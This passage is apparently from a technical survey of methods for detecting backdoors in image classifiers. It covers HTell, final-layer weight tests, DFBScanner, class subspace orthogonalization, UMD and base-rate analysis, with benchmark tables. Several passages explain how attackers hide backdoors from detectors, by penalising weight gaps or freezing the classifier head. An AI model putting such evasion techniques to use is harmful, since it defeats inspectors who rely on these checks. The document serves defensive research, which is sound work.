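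HTell reports a backdoor if the largest class statistic exceeds a fixed threshold, and identifies the class with that statistic as the target. In one test with ten classes, where an even split would give each class a mean of 0.1, the threshold was 0.179. With 43 classes of traffic sign, where an even split would give 0.023, it was 0.081.

MM-BD compares a network's classes with one another, whereas HTell compares the network's most extreme class with those of other networks. To set the thresholds, Yu and colleagues trained 85 clean and 485 backdoored networks and chose the values that detected the most backdoors while keeping false alarms below 5%. Training them all would take about two weeks at 35 minutes per network, the time that Wang and colleagues report for CIFAR-10. The 570 networks cover 20 combinations of dataset and network design, so an inspector who needs only one combination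 would have to train about 28 networks, which would take 17 hours. That is reasonable for a website that screens thousands of uploaded networks, but it is a lot of work for someone who wants to check a single network.

HTell resembles the white-noise method that Borji and Lin used on MNIST, but it averages the network's responses instead of the noise. Averaging its probes would only give a list of activations, in which nobody could recognise a patch. HTell needs a calibrated threshold because even a clean network can heavily favour one class, as Borji and Lin's favoured the digit 8. On CIFAR-10, counting how often each class wins detected 89.3% of the backdoors with 4.8% false alarms, while using the norm detected 96.6% with 3.4%.

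### HTell's results

Yu and colleagues built a benchmark of more than 6,000 backdoored and 700 clean networks, covering four datasets, 14 network designs and 21 attacks. The main test used networks outside the calibration set.

| Test | Backdoored networks | Clean networks | Backdoors found | False alarms | Time per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four datasets | 4,850 | 426 | 99.03% | 2.11% | 12.69 ms |
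| CIFAR-10 | 700 | 147 | 97.43% | 2.72% | 8.54 ms |
| CIFAR-10, smaller sample | 210 | 77 | 98.10% | 3.90% | 8.46 ms |

The overall detection rate mostly reflects results on traffic signs, because 3,010 of the 4,850 backdoored networks classify them. CIFAR-10 was slightly harder, with 18 missed backdoors and four false alarms in the larger test.

Yu and colleagues produced all these figures and trained both the calibration and the test networks. The two sets therefore share training software, default settings and many attacks, which probably makes the thresholds fit better than they would on a network trained by someone else. The results for older methods also call for some caution, because FeatureRE found 75 of 80 CIFAR-10 backdoors in its original test but only 27.6% in this one. MM-BD found 31.9% in this test. The original tests may have been too narrow, but the older methods may also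 have needed more adjustment than a new threshold for each combination of dataset and design.

Most of the backdoored networks had a poisoning rate of 10%. In a separate CIFAR-10 test with patches and three sizes of ResNet, HTell found fewer backdoors as the rate fell, from all 48 at 10% to 46 of 48 at 5% and 43 of 48 at 1%.

An all-to-all or clean-label backdoor may not make any single class stand out. For these, Yu and colleagues compare the whole set of ten responses with its average in clean networks. On CIFAR-10, this detected 343 of 350 all-to-all backdoors, with false alarms on 7 of 105 clean networks, and 39 of 40 clean-label backdoors, with false alarms on 2 of 15 clean networks. This version only flags a network as unusual and does not identify a target.

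An inspector with a large collection of unlabelled networks can rank them by their largest response instead of using a threshold. Yu and colleagues tested this by mixing 10 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks with 100 clean ones. The ranking's average precision, which is 100% if every backdoored network ranks above every clean one, was between 91% and 100% for the four designs they tried.

### Reading the final layer's weights

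With uniform probes, HTell's average logits depend only on the sum of each class's weights and its bias, so an inspector who can read the weights could compute them directly. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) had already proposed a test that uses the average weight of each class in the final layer.

They explain why a backdoor should raise the target's average by following the training updates. Each training image with activations h changes the weights of class i by

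w_i ← w_i + η(y_i − p_i)h,

where η is the step size, p_i is the probability that the network gives to class i, and y_i is 1 if the image has the label i and 0 otherwise. The factor (y_i − p_i) is positive only for images with the label i. An ordinary class therefore accumulates positive multiples of the activations of its own images. The target of an all-to-one backdoor also accumulates them from poisoned images, which still contain many features of their true classes. If a ReLU keeps the activations from being negative, these extra additions push the target's average weight up.

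To decide whether the largest average is an outlier, Fields and colleagues use Dixon's Q, a test for a single outlier in a small sample:

Q = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest).

Suppose a network has eight classes, the largest average weight is 0.010, the next is 0.002 and the smallest is −0.004. Then Q is 0.008/0.014, or 0.57. The published cutoff for eight values at 90% confidence is 0.468, so the test flags the class with the largest average. Q uses only three of the values, so the test can easily give a wrong result. If a network has two target classes with nearly equal averages, the gap between the largest and second largest almost disappears, and Q drops towards zero.

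Fields and colleagues did not test their method on CIFAR-10. On 502 clean and 174 backdoored networks from the TrojAI collection, a cutoff of 0.38 missed 2% of the backdoors triggered by a coloured polygon and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean networks. Backdoors triggered by photo filters were harder to detect. At a false-alarm rate of 9%, the test missed 16.3% of them according to the paper's results table, but 2% according to its text. The cutoffs were chosen using the same networks, so these error rates are somewhat optimistic. On GTSRB, Q separated all 40 backdoored networks from the 20 clean ones.

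The test also missed a backdoor in a network that estimates people's ages. The attack had raised the target class's average weight, but that average had been unusually low beforehand, so the class still did not stand out. An inspector with a single network can measure a class's final average but not how much it has changed. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the natural variation of the final weights differs between network designs and datasets, and an inspector with many clean and backdoored networks can set the cutoff to suit each case.

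### Why one weight statistic is unstable

On the smaller CIFAR-10 sample, Yu and colleagues found that the final-layer test detected 52.4% of the backdoors on average. Detection rates varied enormously between network designs, even when the attack was always a plain patch. The next table shows how many of 32 CIFAR-10 backdoors each method found. It combines their results with those from *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a detector called DFBScanner.

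| Network design | Final-layer test | HTell | DFBScanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| ResNet-18 | 31 | 31 | 32 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 19 | 31 | 32 |
| VGG-16 | 1 | 32 | not tested |
| CNN6, a small network | 1 | not tested | 8 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 0 | 31 | 31 |

The average weight can miss a backdoor in a linear head because the attack succeeds if (w_t − w_j)·δ + (b_t − b_j) is large enough, and many different changes to the head achieve this. Suppose a head has four inputs and the trigger raises only the third activation, by 3. Increasing the target's third weight by 1 and lowering its other three by 1/3 each adds 3 to the target's logit on triggered images but leaves its average weight unchanged. Raising the target's bias by 3 would also add 3 to that logit, but on clean images as well.

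Yu and colleagues observed several of these patterns in real CIFAR-10 networks. In a ResNet-18 with a blended trigger, the target class had an ordinary average weight but the highest bias of the ten classes. In a GoogLeNet, also with a blended trigger, the target's median weight looked normal, but its upper quartile was the highest of any class. In two PreActResNet-18 networks, the target had an unusually long tail of low weights, which lowered its average instead of raising it. This can happen because PreActResNet-18's activations can be negative. If a trigger makes an activation more negative, a negative weight raises the target's score, so Fields and colleagues' argument no longer applies.

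VGG-16 and CNN6 pose another problem because their heads have several layers. Yu and colleagues think the backdoor's effect spreads across these layers, leaving less of it in the last one. HTell can run the whole head, which may be why it did so much better than the final-layer test on VGG-16.

### Combining 62 measurements

DFBScanner deals with this instability by measuring the final layer in many ways. For each class, it computes 12 basic quantities, such as the average weight, the length of the weight vector, the variance of the weights, the bias, and how much the weight vector's direction differs from those of the other classes. It also expresses each quantity in four further forms that compare the class with the rest, for example as a number of standard deviations from the mean. This gives 60 measurements, and two combinations of weight and bias bring the total to 62.

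Many of these are redundant, and some make detection worse. Yu and colleagues therefore trained 160 clean and 864 backdoored networks and used them to select the most useful measurements for each combination of dataset and design. To inspect a new network, DFBScanner does the following:

1. Compute the selected measurements from the final layer, and average them to get one score per class.
2. Compare the list of scores with the average list from clean networks, using cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists have the same proportions.
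3. Report a backdoor if the similarity is below a threshold, and name the class with the highest score as the target.

The clean lists account for classes that naturally have high scores, which the final-layer test can't do. The best single measurement identified the target in only 67.3% of backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, so combining several is worthwhile.

On a sample of 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean networks, DFBScanner found 97.17% of the backdoors and raised two false alarms (0.95% of the clean networks). It took about a millisecond per network on an ordinary processor. On the full set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean networks, the detection rate was almost the same, at 97.22%, but the false-alarm rate rose to 4.19%. Results were weakest on CIFAR-10, where DFBScanner found 90.16% of the backdoors and had a false-alarm rate of 7.14%. The detection rate was 80% for VGG-16 and 66% for CNN6.

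Choosing measurements using known backdoors could tailor the detector to those attacks. To check this, Yu and colleagues configured DFBScanner with a random half of the attacks and tested it on all of them. It found 88.2% of the CIFAR-10 backdoors, with 3.2% false alarms, so the measurements also work on some attacks that were not used to configure it. But DFBScanner and HTell share a first author and much of their benchmark, so good results from one are not independent support for the other.

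### Hiding the backdoor from the head

An attacker who expects the final weights to be tested can control them during training. Fields and colleagues did this on GTSRB by penalising the gap between the target's average weight and the overall average. This removed the gap but lowered accuracy on clean signs from 97.6% to 95.8% and the trigger's success rate from 99.1% to 98.3%. The penalty also left many of the target's weights at nearly the same small negative value, which is obvious in a plot but does not affect Q.

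Freezing the head is simpler and more effective. The attacker trains a clean network, fixes the weights of its head, and then trains only the backbone on poisoned images. A test confined to the frozen layers fails because their weights come from a clean network. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the detection rate to 10.7% for HTell and 11.7% for DFBScanner. It is unclear how much freezing the head reduces accuracy and the trigger's success rate. In the HTell test, accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.2 percentage points and the trigger worked slightly better than before. In the DFBScanner test, accuracy fell by 2.7 points and the trigger's success rate by 9.4 points.

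Feeding HTell's random numbers in one block earlier raised its detection rate on these CIFAR-10 networks to 92.1%. An attacker could freeze that block as well, but would then have less of the network in which to plant the backdoor. MM-BD examines the whole network, so it may still detect a backdoor when the head is clean. It might also miss one, because the backbone only has to turn the trigger into activations that the clean head already assigns to the target class, and these do not necessarily produce an unusual margin.

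## When an innocent class stands out or the target class does not

Most of the detectors described so far report a backdoor when one class has an extreme value, such as an unusually small trigger in Neural Cleanse or an unusually large margin in MM-BD. Yang and colleagues describe two ways this can fail. A clean class may be so easy to tell from the others that its value is extreme without any backdoor, which causes a false alarm. The backdoor may also be so weak that the target class's value stays within the ordinary range, and the detector misses it. The two problems can combine when an easily recognised clean class in a backdoored network has a value close to the target's, so that neither is an outlier.

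A backdoor can be weak in this sense even if its trigger almost always works. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, examined CIFAR-10 networks where a plain patch worked more than 99% of the time. They used a mask to remove the activations the network needs for ordinary classification, then measured how wrong the last layer's predictions were when it used only the rest. The loss was 0.26 for the patch and 2.34 for WaNet's warps. Detectors that look for a strong signal among the activations can therefore do worse on patches, the oldest and simplest attack. In the same study, FeatureRE found 14 of 20 patch backdoors, while Neural Cleanse found all 20.

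### Two contributions to one number

Yang and colleagues observe that the target class's statistic comes from both the trigger and the class's intrinsic features, which are the features by which the network legitimately recognises the class. A clean class's statistic comes only from its intrinsic features. If an inspector could suppress the intrinsic features of every class, the clean classes' statistics would lose most of their value, while the target's would keep the part that comes from the trigger.

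Suppose nine clean classes have margins of 30, 34, 38, 41, 45, 48, 52, 57 and 62. The target class has a margin of 60, with 35 from its intrinsic features and 25 from the trigger. The largest margin belongs to a clean class, and the target does not stand out. Now suppose the inspector can remove four fifths of the intrinsic contribution to every class's margin without affecting the trigger's contribution.

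| | Clean classes | Target | Median | MAD | Target's anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 to 62 | 60 | 46.5 | 9.5 | 1.0 |
| After | 6 to 12.4 | 32 | 9.3 | 1.9 | 8.1 |

The target's margin fell by almost half, but its index rose from 1.0 to 8.1 because the clean classes' margins fell further and became less scattered.

### Class subspace orthogonalization

The method that Yang and colleagues propose for this, class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), is an addition to existing detectors. It needs a few clean images of each class, usually ten. For each class k, it works as follows:

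1. Run the clean images of class k through the network and record their activations a at the last convolutional layer.
2. Learn a mask v, with a value between 0 and 1 for every activation, that minimises ℓ(v·a) − ℓ((1 − v)·a), added up over the images. Here ℓ is the loss for class k when the rest of the network receives only the masked activations.
3. Run the detector's usual search for class k, but add a penalty λC to the quantity that it minimises.
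4. Compare the resulting statistics across classes as before.

The first loss in step 2 is small if the network still recognises the class from the activations the mask keeps. The second is large if the network can't recognise it from the activations the mask removes. Together they push the mask towards the features the network relies on to recognise that class.

The penalty C measures how closely the activations of the search image resemble the intrinsic features. It is the average, over the clean images, of the cosine similarity between the two lists of activations, with negative values counted as zero. C therefore lies between 0 and 1. For MM-BD, the search minimises

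−margin + λC, with λ = 400.

A change that raises C by 0.1 is worthwhile only if it also raises the margin by more than 40. This penalty steers the search away from images that look like the class and towards other features that produce a large margin, such as a trigger. The same penalty works in Neural Cleanse and PT-RED, where it applies to the images that carry the candidate trigger.

The corrected MM-BD detected 96% of a group of patch backdoors. The rate dropped to 88% when it used one mask for all classes instead of one for each. It dropped to 70% when negative similarities were counted, because the search could then lower its penalty by moving towards the opposite of the class's features.

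MM-BD loses one of its advantages with this change, since the original needs no images. However, five images per class gave nearly the same results as ten, and the modified method still found 90% of the patch backdoors when 30% of the images were mislabelled.

### The linear case

Yang and colleagues show that, for a linear classifier, the correction would work perfectly under certain assumptions. Let y be an image with a constant 1 appended, so that the logit of class k is w_k·y with no separate bias. Without the correction, the inspector looks for the image of length 1 that maximizes this logit. That image points along w_k, and its logit is |w_k|, the length of w_k.

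Assume that training builds the weights of a clean class by adding up multiples of that class's own training images. The target's weights contain an extra term αb, where b is an image with the trigger:

w_k = Σ γᵢyᵢ for a clean class, and w_t = Σ γᵢyᵢ + αb for the target.

The search can be restricted to images y that are perpendicular to every clean training image of the class under test. For a clean class, w_k is a sum of only those images, so w_k·y = 0 for every permitted y and the largest logit is zero. For the target class, w_k also includes αb, and the part of αb perpendicular to the clean images still contributes to the logit. The largest logit is the length of that part, which is positive unless b is a linear combination of the clean images.

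Suppose a picture has three pixels and clean images use only the first two. A clean class has the weights (3, 4, 0). The target has the weights (3, 2, 2), where the first two come from its own images and the third comes from the trigger. Over inputs of unit length, the largest logit is 5 for the clean class and √17, or about 4.1, for the target, so the clean class looks more suspicious. If the search is restricted to the third pixel, the largest logit is 0 for the clean class and 2 for the target.

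Neither assumption holds exactly in practice. Ordinary training also subtracts images of other classes from a class's weights, as in the final-layer update rule described earlier, so a clean class would keep a remainder. The 5,000 photographs of a CIFAR-10 class would normally span all 3,073 dimensions, leaving no perpendicular direction for the trigger. The practical method avoids the second problem by using a few images and a penalty instead of a strict requirement, but it loses the guarantee.

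### A test with as little poison as possible

Yang and colleagues trained ten clean CIFAR-10 networks and ten backdoored ones for each attack. They ran each detector on each network five times, with different random seeds, so every percentage below covers 50 trials. To make detection as hard as possible, they chose about the lowest poisoning rate at which the trigger still worked reliably. This was 0.1% for a patch (50 images in the whole training set) and 5% for warps and for the label-consistent attack, which is a clean-label attack. In the networks behind the table, the triggers worked 84% to almost 100% of the time. A detection counts only if the detector also identified the target class.

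| Detector | Clean networks passed | Patch, all-to-one | Warp, all-to-one | Label-consistent | Patch, one-to-one | Patch, one-to-one, with cover images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 72% | 90% | 26% | 0% | 94% | 48% |
| PT-RED | 62% | 0% | 46% | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| MM-BD | 86% | 82% | 90% | 30% | 66% | 40% |
| MM-BD with CSO | 96% | 92% | 88% | 76% | 96% | 70% |

The correction reduced MM-BD's false alarms from 14% to 4% and raised its detection rate for every attack in the table except the warp. Reducing false alarms usually means missing more attacks, so an improvement in both suggests that the corrected statistic separates the classes better.

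The last two columns show how much a detector can depend on collateral damage. The one-to-one patch sent 54% of the images from uninvolved classes to the target class, which made the backdoor almost as easy to detect with Neural Cleanse as an all-to-one attack. When the training set also contained 50 cover images (pictures with the trigger and their correct labels), that share fell to 25%, and all the detectors except PT-RED found far fewer of the backdoors. With 150 cover images, the share fell to 12%, and MM-BD with CSO found only 46% of the backdoors.

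These detection rates are much lower than those in the original papers, and the low poisoning rates explain a good deal of the difference. At a poisoning rate of 10%, plain MM-BD found 78% of the label-consistent backdoors instead of 30%, and the corrected version found all of them. Unicorn, a detector that searches for triggers in several kinds of space, found 54% of patch backdoors here, compared with 95% in its own paper at a poisoning rate of 5%. It also raised false alarms in 48% of the trials on clean networks, so the 54% is little evidence that it can tell backdoored networks from clean ones.

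The evidence is weakest for the clean networks. The improvement from 86% to 96% means that false alarms fell from seven to two in 50 trials, but each network was tested five times, so two unusual networks could account for all seven. The improvement did recur on other data, with clean networks passing 86% of the time instead of 76% on GTSRB and 88% instead of 78% on 40 classes of Tiny ImageNet. Neural Cleanse detected all the patches on Tiny ImageNet, but it also flagged the clean networks there in 90% of the trials, so its detections are little evidence of a backdoor.

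Yang and colleagues were testing their own method, and two of them had helped develop PT-RED and MM-BD. They had no obvious reason to make the uncorrected versions look bad, but they chose the attacks and the settings. On these networks, a penalty weight of 400 did at least as well as the four other values they tried, and clean networks passed less often when the weight was much lower or higher (84% at 100 and 90% at 800). An inspector with a different network would not know the best value in advance.

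### Backdoors that the correction still misses

With a single source class, MM-BD with CSO found 20% of the backdoors that used warps and 36% of those that used Bpp, a trigger that reduces the number of colours in the picture. Plain MM-BD found none of either. PT-RED found all the one-to-one chessboard backdoors, while MM-BD with CSO found 78%. For an attack designed to make poisoned and clean activations indistinguishable, adding CSO raised MM-BD's detection rate from 0% to 40%.

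The method depends on the trigger's features being different from the target class's intrinsic ones. Yang and colleagues measured this with the same cosine similarity that the penalty uses. In the Bpp networks, clean images of the target class had a similarity of 0.73 to the class's intrinsic features, and images of other classes with the trigger had 0.63. For a one-pixel trigger, the figures were 0.71 and 0.27. As expected, the corrected MM-BD found 36% of the all-to-one Bpp backdoors and 100% of the one-pixel ones. But similarity can't be the whole explanation, because the method still missed about a quarter of the label-consistent backdoors, whose trigger had a similarity of only 0.22.

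The network design also matters. For a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small squares, the correction raised the detection rate from 42% to 78% with patches, but only from 0% to 20% with cover images.

### When many classes are targets

Suppressing intrinsic features doesn't help if the backdoor has no single target class. An all-to-all backdoor shifts the statistics of all classes together, so the inspector needs to look for something other than a single outlier.

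UMD, by Xiang and colleagues, looks for a group of class pairs that share a trigger. If the trigger makes the network label every digit as the next one, a change that turns a 3 into a 4 by activating the backdoor should also turn a 7 into an 8. In a clean network, a change that makes a 3 look like a 4 has no reason to do this. UMD uses the difference as follows:

1. For every ordered pair of classes, search for a small trigger that moves images of the source to the target.
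2. Apply each trigger to the source images of every other pair, and record how often the network assigns them to that pair's target. This rate is the transferability from one pair to the other.
3. Find a group of pairs with high transferability among themselves and low transferability to pairs outside the group. No two pairs in the group may have the same source.
4. Test whether the triggers of that group are unusually small.

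In step 3, the program scores each candidate group. It computes each member's average transferability to and from the rest of the group, takes the lowest of these averages, and subtracts the highest average transferability from the group to any pair outside it. Without the subtraction, the best group would usually be just the two pairs with the highest transferability to each other. The program starts with two pairs, repeatedly adds the best remaining pair, and keeps the group size with the highest score.

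A clean network also has a best group, so the fourth step is necessary. UMD takes the reciprocal of each trigger's size and computes

(median of the group − median of the other pairs) / (1.4826 × MAD of the other pairs).

UMD reports a backdoor if this exceeds a threshold that rises with the number of pairs outside the group. Like PT-RED, it leaves the suspected pairs out when it estimates what is normal. An all-to-all backdoor with ten classes involves only ten of the 90 pairs, so 80 ordinary pairs remain for comparison, even though every class is a target.

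Xiang and colleagues prove that, for a perfect attack and a perfect search, transferability from one backdoor pair to another is at least as high as from a backdoor pair to a pair without a backdoor. The two can be equal under the theorem, so experiments are needed to show whether the gap is large enough to be useful.

They trained 20 CIFAR-10 networks for each attack, half with a patch and half with a faint X-shaped pattern, and ten clean networks. The table shows how many networks each method judged correctly. Columns that give a number of pairs refer to randomly chosen pairs with different source classes. K-Arm is the pixel-pattern detector from the FeatureRE test.

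| Detector | Clean | All-to-one | 2 pairs | 5 pairs | 8 pairs | All-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 60% | 55% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| PT-RED | 70% | 55% | 40% | 35% | 30% | 45% |
| K-Arm | set in advance | 100% | 90% | 70% | 65% | 45% |
| UMD | 90% | 90% | 90% | 95% | 85% | 95% |

Neural Cleanse flagged 40% of the clean networks, a larger share than in any group of networks with several pairs, so its alarms were not evidence of these backdoors. K-Arm's detection rate fell steadily as the number of pairs grew, even though Xiang and colleagues set its threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate using networks known to be clean. UMD's results hardly depended on the number of pairs. In the all-to-all networks it flagged, it also identified 98% of the pairs correctly.

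The grouping step controls false alarms. Some ordinary pairs have very small triggers because the two classes are similar, which Xiang and colleagues call an intrinsic backdoor. A version of UMD that skipped the grouping and looked for outliers among all 90 trigger sizes flagged all ten clean networks, while the full method flagged one. A single pair with an unusually small trigger has little effect on the median of a group, and its trigger probably won't transfer to unrelated pairs.

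Intrinsic features can still interfere with UMD, which worked better when each trigger search used fewer images than PT-RED's default. Xiang and colleagues explain that a trigger built from many images may contain real features of the target class, which transfer to other pairs with the same target. UMD was also weaker on clean-label attacks, flagging 60% of the backdoored networks.

It flagged 80% of networks with a one-to-one backdoor, although such a backdoor has only one pair and therefore no group. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to collateral damage, which creates additional pairs. Limiting the collateral damage should therefore make a backdoor harder to detect, but they did not test this.

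### Comparing published detection rates

Many studies have measured Neural Cleanse's detection rate, and their results show how much such a rate depends on who measured it. All the results in this table are for CIFAR-10.

| Study | Backdoors in the test | Backdoors found | Clean networks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Patches in ResNet-18 | 100% | 100% |
| Yang and colleagues | Patches, 0.1% poisoning rate | 90% | 72% |
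| Xiang and colleagues | Patches and faint patterns, all-to-one | 55% | 60% |
| Yu and colleagues | Many kinds of trigger, several network designs | 53% | 82% |

The differences in the third column are partly due to the attacks. The false-alarm rates in the fourth column, which range from 0% to 40%, are harder to explain because the clean networks were all trained on the ordinary CIFAR-10 images. These networks differed in design and training, and the detectors probably differed in their settings. For instance, Yu and colleagues tuned the threshold of each older method separately for each combination of dataset and design, while Xiang and colleagues used a fixed confidence level.

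BTI-DBF, a 2024 detector that rebuilds a trigger without trying each target in turn, gave even more contradictory results. Xu and colleagues report that it flagged none of 20 clean networks and found 5 of 20 patch backdoors. In tests by Yang and colleagues, it flagged the clean networks in every trial and found 72% of the patch backdoors. The method names whichever class the network predicts most often, so Yang and colleagues had to add their own rule for deciding whether a network is clean. They flagged a network if that class received more than a tenth of the predictions, the share it would get from an even split. With a much stricter rule, the false alarm rate fell to 60% and the detection rate to 12%.

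Abad and colleagues looked for such problems in 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025. The review covers detectors as well as methods that clean the data or repair the network. More than 73% of the papers used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% used the full ImageNet collection. The most common attacks were the plain patch and the blend, both from 2017, and none of the five most common was newer than 2021. Most papers did not discuss what the defence does to a network without a backdoor, so a paper on a detector may not report a false-alarm rate.

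Poisoning rates of 1% and 5% were the most common, and only about 5% of the papers used a rate as low as 0.5%. Yang and colleagues used patches at a rate of 0.1%, well below the usual range. Their lower detection rates show how far the older results apply, more than they contradict them.

Abad and colleagues also ran Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN on their own backdoored networks, ten for each setting, using MNIST and CIFAR-100. The detectors found patch backdoors in different network designs but missed Narcissus, a clean-label attack, when it worked. When the team repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times with other defences, the attack success rate after the defence was applied varied widely between runs for more than half of those defences. A single run can therefore be misleading.

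The review covers only nine conferences and no journals. Its tests used each defence's default settings, which Abad and colleagues acknowledge probably made some defences look worse than they are. Four of the review's authors also wrote the paper on BAN, one of the detectors it compares.

An attacker who knows which test an inspector will use can train the network to pass it, and only about 58% of the reviewed papers considered such an attacker.

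### What an alarm is worth when backdoors are rare

Even an accurate detection rate doesn't give an inspector the probability that a flagged network has a backdoor. That also depends on how common backdoors are among the networks the inspector examines. If a share π of the networks is backdoored, the share of alarms that are true is

π × detection rate / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate).

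Suppose an inspector examines 10,000 networks, of which 100 (1%) are backdoored and 9,900 are clean. The first two rows use Yang and colleagues' results for all-to-one patches on CIFAR-10, and the third uses Yu and colleagues' overall results for HTell.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-BD | 82% | 14% | 82 | 1,386 | 6% |
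| MM-BD with CSO | 92% | 4% | 92 | 396 | 19% |
| HTell | 99% | 2.1% | 99 | 209 | 32% |

Most alarms are false in all three cases, because there are 99 clean networks for every backdoored one. Replacing MM-BD with the corrected version adds ten true alarms and removes 990 false ones. When backdoors are rare, lowering the false-alarm rate matters much more than finding the last few backdoors.

This is hard to see in research papers, because their test sets contain far more backdoored networks than an inspector would normally encounter. In HTell's main test, 92% of the networks were backdoored, so about 99.8% of its alarms were true. Yu and colleagues also tested a detector called BARBIE, which flagged 86% of the backdoored CIFAR-10 networks but also 62% of the clean ones. If 1% of networks had backdoors, only 1.4% of BARBIE's alarms would be true, so an alarm would barely raise the probability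 that a network was backdoored.

The calculation is also sensitive to errors in the false-alarm rate. The corrected MM-BD's 4% rate comes from two false alarms in 50 trials on ten networks. If the true rate were 10%, the share of alarms that are true would drop from 19% to about 8.5%. For plain MM-BD, Yu and colleagues measured a detection rate of 32% and a false-alarm rate of 26% on CIFAR-10. Those rates would reduce its share from 6% to 1.2%.

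A negative result is more reassuring. Of the 8,532 networks that MM-BD would pass in the example, 18 would have a backdoor, or about 0.2%, compared with 1% before the test. But the 0.2% figure assumes a plain patch. For the label-consistent attack, MM-BD would miss 70 of the 100 backdoored networks, and about 0.8% of the networks that passed would have a backdoor.

An inspector with a specific reason to suspect a network starts from a higher probability that it is backdoored. If half of the networks from some source were backdoored, 85% of MM-BD's alarms would be true, as would 96% of the corrected version's.

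A second, different test can also raise the probability of a backdoor. If the corrected MM-BD and HTell made independent errors and both flagged the same network, the probability would rise from 1% to about 92%. Running one detector again with a new random seed would add much less, because an unusual clean network may trigger a false alarm every time. The errors of two different detectors may also be correlated, because a clean class with very distinctive features could have both an unusually large margin and an unusually strong response in the head.
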